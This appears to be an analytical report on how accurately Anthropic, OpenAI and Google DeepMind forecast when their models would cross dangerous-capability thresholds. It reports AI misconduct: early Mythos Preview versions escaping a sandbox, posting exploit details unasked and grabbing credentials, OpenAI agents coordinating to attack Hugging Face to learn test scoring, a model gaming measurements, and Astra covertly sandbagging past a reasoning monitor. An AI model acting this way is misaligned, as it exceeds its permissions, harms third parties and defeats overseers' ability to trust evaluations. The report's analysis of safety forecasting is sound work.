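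Knowing that the model would be strong also didn't enable Anthropic to predict what it would do. The early version passed the 24-hour review, and Anthropic later admitted that it had not been aware of how risky such versions were when it began using them internally. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and sent the message, then posted details of the exploit on several public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials and gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

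Anthropic explains that its automated tests struggle to imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where these incidents happened. It found no equally severe cases with the final version. The incidents matter for forecasting because they combined an unwanted tendency to push through obstacles with a new ability to hack well enough to succeed. Opus 4.6 was more prone to unwanted actions than these early versions, but less able to carry them out.

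### How big was the jump?

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a measure of whether its progress was speeding up. It is based on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots the scores of its own models against time, keeping only those that were better than every earlier one. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the slopes:

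$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{index points per month after the breakpoint}}{\text{index points per month before the breakpoint}}$$

A ratio of 1 means progress continued at the old pace, and a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of breakpoint can matter so much. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, each three points better than the last, so progress is one point a month. Two months after the latest release, it releases one that is six points better. The table uses straight lines between the ends of each segment, which is simpler than Anthropic's fit.

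| Breakpoint | Points gained since then | Months | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest earlier model | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| The model before that | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Two models before | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

One unusually good model is enough to produce all three ratios. A later breakpoint gives a higher ratio because less ordinary progress is averaged in with the jump. A spread like Anthropic's could therefore come from a single jump, after which progress might return to its old pace.

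The score for Mythos Preview is also uncertain. To estimate the error, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the model's score varied a lot. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for it and few are at its level, so a different but equally reasonable selection could make it look stronger or weaker. Anthropic also checked whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release, by redoing the calculation with only the data available at the time. It concluded that Mythos Preview's gains were "above the previous trend", but said that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

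The cyberattack results are easier to interpret. In the table's Firefox test, a model tries to turn known crashes in Firefox 147 into working attacks.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Anthropic ran 35 challenges) | Nearly all, given 30 attempts at each | All, on every one of 10 attempts |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws in 1,507 real cases) | 67% | 83% |
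| Firefox 147 | Exploited one bug, unreliably | Exploited four bugs, reliably |

Cybench can barely measure the size of the jump, because Opus 4.6 had already come close to the maximum score. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6. The biggest change was on the Firefox test. When Anthropic first worked with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. In the later test of 250 trials, Mythos Preview could reliably pick out the bugs most useful to an attacker and exploit them. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed those bugs and ran the test again. The test is easier than a real attack because it leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

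Opus 4.6's Firefox record would have given a forecaster very little evidence. Two successes in several hundred attempts could have been a fluke or the start of a steep rise. OpenAI's method for predicting GPT-4's coding results would barely have been usable, because it requires every smaller model to succeed at least occasionally.

Outside partners who tested an early version got similar results. The model was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed another simulation, of systems that run industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Epoch AI estimated that the model's cyber ability was about seven months ahead of trend. A company that planned its safeguards by that trend would have expected a model this strong around November 2026.

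In the virus-protocol trial, biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6 under the same three-day limit. That result would have met Anthropic's earlier cutoff of 4.5 but is far from the current one of 1.8. Anthropic also conceded that, on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met its threshold for novel weapons, because they significantly helped expert teams by making them generally more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May.

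### Which of the February conditions did it meet?

| February condition | What Anthropic reported in April | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the reinforcement learning episodes, or pre-training gains worth five times the compute | No figures in its description of the training | Unknown |
| More than 60% on SHADE-Arena | About 4–5%, with a stricter monitor | No |
| Less than half of Opus 4.6's failure rate on any sabotage test | On SHADE-Arena, about 95–96%, against at least 97% for Opus 4.6 | Not on this test |
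| Reasoning gains worth three months of early-2025 progress | A larger gap in capabilities than between earlier releases | Very probably |
| A new model in broad use, including inside the company | Internal use from February 24 | Yes |

Anthropic set the 60% limit on SHADE-Arena for a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4, but tested Mythos Preview against one based on Opus 4.6 that reasons about the model's actions before scoring them. The change makes sense because the new monitor is closer to what the company uses internally, but Mythos Preview would probably have scored higher against the older, weaker one. It seems unlikely that it would have reached 60%, though the published results aren't enough to be sure.

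The fivefold condition was meant to test whether progress was gradual, but outsiders cannot check whether it was met because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. The condition also counts only the number of episodes in reinforcement learning, whereas in pre-training it counts gains by their effect. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers. If such an advance makes each reinforcement learning episode more useful, a model can improve dramatically without five times as many episodes.

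Read plainly, though, the assumption failed. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most of its previous releases. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, gave the company's argument from experience less weight for this reason. Anthropic also reassessed the risk, as the February list called for, and concluded that it was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The list succeeded in making the company reconsider, but it gave outsiders no indication that this would happen within six weeks.

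### A danger that was not on the list

The four categories in the February report were sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. Cyberattack was not a separate category and came up mainly in discussions of other risks. For example, Anthropic named cyberwarfare as one of several fields in which AI might automate research. Since the policy had no threshold for cyberattack, it did not require the company to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed in a footnote that the decision to do so did "not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

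Anthropic kept the list short to concentrate on a few catastrophic risks, by which it meant the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A new pathogen might cause harm on that scale, while a hacker who shuts down a hospital network causes serious but lesser harm. Anthropic also said that it considered other risks important and worked on them elsewhere.

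This argument depends heavily on how severe a harm has to be to count. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much lower standard, which covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. A large cyberattack could plausibly reach the damage threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattack might not be catastrophic enough by itself, but still found it odd that the company was leaving it out in August. He wrote that, in practice, "I think you need to deal with it".

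Anthropic partly foresaw the kind of danger its next model would pose. It had been testing models for cyber abilities for years, and with Opus 4.6 it had reported abilities that it expected to appear later. It left cyber risk out of its list of the most catastrophic risks, but that doesn't mean it predicted the risk wouldn't arrive. It also recognised the danger before releasing Mythos Preview and made the costly decision to restrict access.

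But the list affected what Anthropic had ready. A threshold set in 2023 for biological weapons had led the company to build filters, which were in place when Opus 4 made them necessary or nearly so. For cyberattacks, Anthropic was still developing the safeguards that a general release would need. It monitored Mythos Preview for three levels of misuse, from clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms to ordinary searches for vulnerabilities, but blocked none of it automatically so that trusted defenders could work freely. Restricting access to partners limited the risk of misuse, as finished safeguards might otherwise have done. Anthropic said that in future models on general release, it would block the first level and often the second, which includes developing exploits.

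Adding a cyber threshold in February 2026 would have made little difference because the model was about to enter internal use. To be useful, the threshold would have had to come at least a year earlier, when models were much weaker at hacking. OpenAI did have cyber thresholds, and since December 2025 it had been planning as though each new model might reach the High threshold. I think the better criticism of Anthropic is that its policy had no rule for the ability that turned out to matter most. Its good decision in April was therefore voluntary, and nothing required it to decide the same way next time.

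### Did AI cause the acceleration?

In April, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covered models that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The slope ratio's range of 1.86 to 4.3 includes 2, so the pace may well have doubled. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the speedup and that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

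Anthropic based that verdict mainly on its staff's extensive daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures Anthropic published, the model finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic then gave four reasons why the acceleration did not come from AI.

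The most direct reason is that human researchers made the advances behind the gains. Anthropic interviewed those researchers, who said that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. The public can't check this because the details are commercially sensitive, and Anthropic called it the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", though some outside reviewers did receive more information. Interviews are also better for identifying who had an idea than for measuring how much AI sped up the work. A researcher could sincerely say that an idea was theirs even if AI wrote much of the code that tested it. Anthropic can also trace only the gains it was able to identify.

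Another reason is that the steeper slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution must have come from earlier models, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This is correct, but it doesn't show that AI played no part. If AI did cause the acceleration, it would have been Opus 4.6 or its predecessors, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold. The slope also cannot show that Mythos Preview is below the threshold, because its effect on research would appear only in later models.

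Anthropic's third reason involves some arithmetic. It asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI at all, and the average answer was about fourfold. But research also needs computing power for large experiments, so making people four times as productive does not make progress four times as fast. Anthropic used an elasticity, a number that describes how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. It did not publish the number. In the simplest version, with productivity multiplied by *u* and a constant elasticity *ε*, the speed of progress is multiplied by

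$$m = u^{\varepsilon}$$

Anthropic said that *m* was below 2 and that doubling progress would take a productivity increase about ten times larger than the one it saw, so roughly 40-fold. In this simple version, that implies an elasticity of about 0.19. The table shows what happens if the true elasticity is higher.

| Elasticity | Speed of progress with 4-fold productivity | Productivity needed to double progress |
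|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | 38-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 5.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4-fold |

If the elasticity is 0.19, Anthropic is far from the point where AI doubles its progress, but if it is 0.5, Anthropic has already reached that point. The conclusion that *m* is below 2 therefore holds for any elasticity under 0.5, but the reassuring claim about a tenfold gap holds only near the bottom of the range. Staff may also exaggerate how much the model helps them, since such surveys are hard to answer accurately, but that would make the company's conclusion safer. A mistake in the elasticity is more worrying because few people outside the company could notice it.

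Finally, Anthropic looked into early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each time, the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. These checks are useful evidence against a dramatic breakthrough by the model, but weaker evidence against many small improvements, which nobody would report as a major contribution. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had followed up only on positive claims, so it could correct exaggerations but not find overlooked contributions.

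Anthropic called the four reasons independent. They do use different evidence, but the interviews concern the acceleration that had already happened, while the survey and the follow-up checks concern what Mythos Preview was adding by April. The company's case about the past therefore rests almost entirely on interviews that the public cannot see, and its case about the present rests mostly on an estimate of the elasticity. I find the conclusion plausible, partly because AI-driven acceleration should get stronger with each better model, and outsiders could look for that in the months that followed.

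### From Mythos Preview to Model 2

In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model but also a greater risk than any earlier one, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The company wrote that it would "likely assess a higher level of risk" if a much more capable future model had similar tendencies. To keep risk low, it would have to improve its safeguards faster. Three days later, Anthropic revised the update to clarify that this applied to failures similar to those it had seen in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks.

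This is a forecast of what Anthropic itself would conclude if a much more capable model arrived. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partially tests it. The report covers Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and a stronger internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

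The risk estimate rose, as Anthropic had predicted, but the condition attached to that prediction was not really met. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and said that it was not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Incidents of model misbehaviour played a large part in the increase, and the estimate would probably have risen even without a stronger model. Mowshowitz recounts that, in one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

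The figures reported from August also allow a rough check of whether the acceleration continued. The index values come from 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report that took them from a social media post. The other column gives scores on an internal test based on Anthropic's real research tasks, on which its human researchers succeed 85% of the time.

| Model | AECI, August values | Internal research tasks |
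|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |

These index values come from a different fit than the April ones, so they can only be compared with each other. Model 2 is 3.88 points above Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points is about a month of progress, so the gain would equal about two and a half months of progress. But more than four and a half months passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and July 15, the last day the August report covers. On this index, the jump of early 2026 looks like a single step followed by slower progress. Extending the steepest April slope would have predicted too large a gain, so Anthropic was right not to assume that the slope would continue.

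Results on the research tasks show the opposite pattern. Model 2 scored eight percentage points higher than Mythos Preview, while Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor despite its higher index value. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underestimates Model 2, because Anthropic may have trained it for internal work without adding all the general skills a public model needs. If he is right, a general index is a poor measure of the ability the research threshold covers.

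In August, Anthropic still said that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but the margin had narrowed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster. It was also less confident in its assessment than before, because models had become too capable for its most concrete tests and it was seeing early signs of acceleration. An elasticity between 0.2 and 0.4 in the simple formula above would fit this description, and so would a gradual approach to the threshold.

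Anthropic's first Risk Report appeared in February, just as a much stronger model entered internal use. The August report, by contrast, included the company's strongest internal model, even though Anthropic had no plans to release it. It also listed among the limitations of its case that "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale", whereas the February report had relied on progress being gradual. However, Anthropic's misalignment assessment still covers only existing models. Mowshowitz wanted the company to add projections of the risks from future models, which readers could have compared with the next report.

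## How accurate were OpenAI's warnings about its coming models?

OpenAI rates its models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In each area, a model can be below High, High, or Critical. Since early 2025, OpenAI has publicly stated several times what it expected of upcoming models, and those statements can be compared with the ratings it later gave.

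| Model | Release | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
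| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI's models crossed four thresholds in these 19 months. The company warned the public before a model reached High in biology and before one reached High in cyberattack. It announced a possible Critical model only after testing it. For self-improvement, it had set a goal with a date, but it does not seem to have warned that a model was about to reach High.

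### Biology: one month's notice

In system cards from early 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of High in biology. In June it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach that level, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that he expected this of "some of the successors of our o3". Axios' headline, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), was stronger than OpenAI's own statements, since the company gave no exact timeframe.

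OpenAI's main warning was right. A month later, the company released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI calls it the first model it treated as High in biology.

The June warning may not have taken much foresight. A developer usually has a nearly finished model to test a month before launch. OpenAI also wrote in the June post that it ran its dangerous-capability tests during training to get "early and regular snapshots", so it had probably already seen results from the model behind ChatGPT agent or a similar one. The system cards from the start of the year are better evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI was then extrapolating from models it had rated below High.

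It is still unclear whether ChatGPT agent had the dangerous capability. OpenAI classified it as though it did, as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 14 months later, gives the same reason for classifying a much stronger model that way. The card includes four tests of whether a model can solve laboratory problems as well as experts. For each test, OpenAI used human experts' scores to set the level that would cause concern.

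| Test | Level for concern | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the level for concern on three of the four tests, but the multiple-choice result depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers. Judging from the scores, Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 (86%) correctly, so it would probably have passed if its safety training had not made it refuse.

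OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is cautious but can mislead forecasters. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in scores to safety training. Anyone who extended the trend in the adjusted scores might mistake what is mostly a rise in refusals for growing knowledge of biology.

OpenAI said it may still change its conclusion based on laboratory studies of how much models help people. In its 2025 warning, it correctly predicted how it would rate its models, but nobody has yet established whether those models can give novices the help the threshold describes.

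OpenAI is now "beginning to prepare" for the Critical level in biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. It has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders and is working through four scenarios. It gave no date for reaching that level, but its new tests offer some basis for estimating one. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the level for concern is 0.60. If each new flagship model gained another 0.10, the second one after Astra would reach the level for concern. But on another protein test, where that level is 0.600, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, which shows no improvement from which to project a date.

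The evidence on the next model was largely similar. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found mixed changes and no "distinct step change" in biology in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, saw small net progress on OpenAI's Critical-level tests. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical rating, but was "not so confident that they don't".

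### Cyberattack: planning for every model to be High

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 27% of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. In these challenges, a model has to break into a practice system to get a piece of text that testers have hidden there. OpenAI said it expected this trajectory to continue and would plan as though each new model could reach the level it calls High. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial facilities.

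Those two scores gave OpenAI good reason to prepare, but it could not tell from them when a model would reach High. Another gain of 49 points in three months would have put the score at 125%, which is impossible. The S-shaped curve that forecasters usually fit to benchmark scores gives about 96% for February 2026, which leaves the test almost no room to measure further improvement. Solving 96% of practice challenges also doesn't prove that a model can break into a well-defended company. By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had stopped using the test because it was saturated.

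OpenAI wrote in December that each new model "could" reach High. Axios reported this under the headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, and the word "likely" made the statement sound more like a forecast.

Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the company issued the warning because models could now work for extended periods. He also said that defenders could "pretty easily" catch the resulting brute-force attacks in any defended environment. He was talking about one kind of attack, but the remark suggests that OpenAI was not yet very worried about well-protected targets. Nine months later, OpenAI had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in such targets.

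OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyberattack capability in February 2026, about two months after the warning, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which is for programming. If OpenAI released any models between the warning and February, it had planned for them as possibly High and then rated them lower. By July, the assumption that a new model might be High was right for a whole family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna as High.

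A blanket assumption like this cannot miss a High model, because it covers every model. Suppose a developer releases ten models and six turn out to be High (invented numbers). If "each model could be High" counts as a yes for all ten, the developer has six hits, four false alarms and no misses. Stating a probability of 100% for each model gives a Brier score of 0.40. Stating 60% for each gives a much better score of 0.24, but both forecasts are the same for every model, so neither shows which models will be High or when the change will come.

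The assumption made sense as a plan, because OpenAI was going to need access rules for security professionals anyway. In December it announced a programme to give vetted defenders stronger capabilities, and it says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. But the assumption covered only High, and the company had no similar public plan for a model that went straight past that level.

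### Critical: a conclusion reached overnight

OpenAI rates a model's cyberattack capability Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also gives this rating if the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross this threshold. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. The company acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

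On August 7, four weeks after publishing Sol's system card, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI reached this conclusion "last night", after tests over the previous few days. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

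OpenAI seems to have given no earlier public warning about Critical, and the pause suggests that it had not acted on a private one. Its framework requires additional safeguards during development for any model that the company forecasts will reach Critical. If OpenAI had made that forecast for Astra, the safeguards should have been in place before August, and there would have been little need to pause. The company may have thought Critical possible but unlikely, and the framework does not specify how likely it must be before the safeguards are required.

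There were reasons to expect that the model after Sol would cross the threshold. Four months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which reliably turned Firefox bugs into working attacks in a simplified test. In OpenAI's own results from June, Sol scored zero for complete attacks on a browser but could already produce parts of one. OpenAI correctly treated this as evidence that Sol was below the threshold, but it was also evidence that the next model might cross it.

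OpenAI compared the August announcement to its biology warning of June 2025 and said it was applying the same principle. The public got about the same notice both times, with Astra coming out on September 3, 27 days after the August announcement. But in June 2025 the company had already put early versions of its safeguards on weaker models, while in August 2026 it was adding security controls to a model that its staff were already using.

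OpenAI reached a firm conclusion in 25 days, whereas its High rating in biology is still precautionary after more than a year. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and on September 1 OpenAI concluded that it did. Cyberattack capability is easier to determine because an attack on a test system either works or fails, and testers can find out within hours.

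| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Software like that in OpenAI's internal systems (22 targets) | 1 | 10 |
| Flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| Long attack exercises (10 challenges) | 6 | 9 |
| Analysing programs without their source code, four attempts each | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The security company Irregular ran the 226-challenge and 10-challenge tests, and OpenAI reported the rest. In separate trials, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and watched without contributing ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

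Not all the evidence points to Critical. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published expert trials cover one browser and one operating system, so the rating involved some judgement about how far these results generalise. It is still much better supported than the biology rating because it rests on attacks that worked.

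Because of the short notice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built and tested protections. By September 1, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted, and at first it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. With more notice, it might have been able to make the safeguards more precise before launch.

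OpenAI's rule allows it to release a model at the Critical level once it judges that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Axios had described this rule slightly inaccurately in December, writing that such models are unsafe to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two more Critical models in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

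### What OpenAI did not expect its agents to do

In July 2026, weeks before the Astra announcement, OpenAI's agents unexpectedly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and attack practice targets. An independent investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers.

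The agents' ability to do this should not have been a complete surprise. OpenAI had been treating its models as High since February, and the definition of High includes meaningful help with complex intrusions. But OpenAI failed to anticipate that agents would attack a real company without being told to, and that they would work together. Its capability thresholds describe what a model can do, so even a perfect forecast of when models would cross them would not have predicted this behavior.

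The number of agents also matters. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of starting such an attack, there was a 70% chance that at least one would. Once one agent had started and could post messages to the others, the rest no longer had to come up with the idea themselves. A developer that tests agents one at a time could measure fairly accurately how likely each is to start an attack, yet not learn that more than half of them would join in.

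OpenAI later built a test that might have exposed the danger in advance. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation, some of them impossible, and placed a decoy nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol attacked the decoy in 56% of these tests when OpenAI turned off its production safeguards. At that rate, a few dozen trials before July would have revealed the problem. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident, when it knew what to look for. California has since sued the company, alleging that the attack was foreseeable.

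According to OpenAI, the safeguards it used for the public at the time would probably have prevented the break-in. This suggests a gap in its planning, because its 2025 warnings concentrated on safeguards for released models, and its framework called for additional safeguards during development only at the Critical level. But testers often switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, so a model can be at its most dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to secure its systems. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

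Astra never attacked the decoy in the same tests, a large improvement over Sol. But six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". One reason Astra might behave differently elsewhere is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

### The research intern arrives on time

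OpenAI's most precisely dated prediction was about automating its own research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him calling these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme.

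In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, an automated research intern (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). According to Ammon News, the intern is AI that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced researcher several days.

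By this account, the prediction was right to the month, eleven months ahead. None of OpenAI's threshold warnings was nearly as specific. But the prediction was also a goal that OpenAI could put staff and computing power toward, and the company itself decided when it had succeeded. Altman's October statement did not mention a test that a system would have to pass to count as an intern. The September definition says that the system "can" carry out such tasks but gives no success rate, so it covers a system that succeeds a third of the time as well as one that nearly always does.

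One test in the Astra system card provides a rough check. OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra solved 32 of them (78%). This supports the claim that AI can do some research tasks of about that length. But debugging is only one part of a researcher's job, and OpenAI cautioned that Astra's good results on training a small language model did not show that it could design and run training at the frontier.

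Days before announcing the intern, OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement. The two statements are compatible because High is a higher standard than an intern. OpenAI's framework sets it at roughly the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. In its assessment of Astra's research abilities, OpenAI did not estimate when a later model would meet that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra met it on November 17, 75 days after the card came out.

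Mowshowitz thought this was to be expected and praised OpenAI for admitting it. However, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it is deploying "externally", which leaves open whether an internal model got there earlier. For biology and cyberattack, most potential attackers get access when a model is publicly released. But a model that speeds up AI research can have its main effect inside the company months before release, so the capability may have arrived before the November date.

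Ratings below a threshold have also become harder to trust. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A correct forecast that a model will cross a threshold could therefore appear wrong because the model hid its capabilities during testing.

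Altman's other date, March 2028, is the goal for an automated AI researcher and has not yet arrived. OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress towards one. A true automated researcher might come close to the Critical level in self-improvement, which OpenAI defines partly as a superhuman research agent. OpenAI has not said whether it regards the March 2028 goal as a forecast that a model will reach Critical, which would require additional safeguards during development.

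## What do Google DeepMind and other developers say in advance?

OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach a dangerous level, but Google DeepMind rarely makes such announcements. Its main prediction is built into its testing procedure, and the company in effect renews it with each round of tests. Meta, Amazon, xAI and the leading Chinese developers have made far fewer public predictions that anyone could check against results.

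### What an alert predicts

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets an alert threshold below each one. When it introduced this system, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run its early-warning tests often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical capability level.

Google DeepMind explains its prediction most clearly in the model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This yes-or-no forecast would be wrong if one of those later models did reach it. To reduce that risk, the company also runs tests when it detects a significant jump in capability.

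Google DeepMind makes a much weaker prediction when a model reaches the alert threshold than when it doesn't. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the alert as a sign that a model "may" reach the critical level before the next assessment, which remains true even if no model does. So outsiders can check the company's predictions when there is no alert, but hardly at all when there is one.

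| Model | Date | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | No alert | Alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert; critical level not ruled out at first | Alert |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No alert, under revised rules | Alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No alert | Alert |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Alert | Alert |

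Google DeepMind concluded that none of these models had reached a critical level.

### Cyberattack: an alert that stayed on

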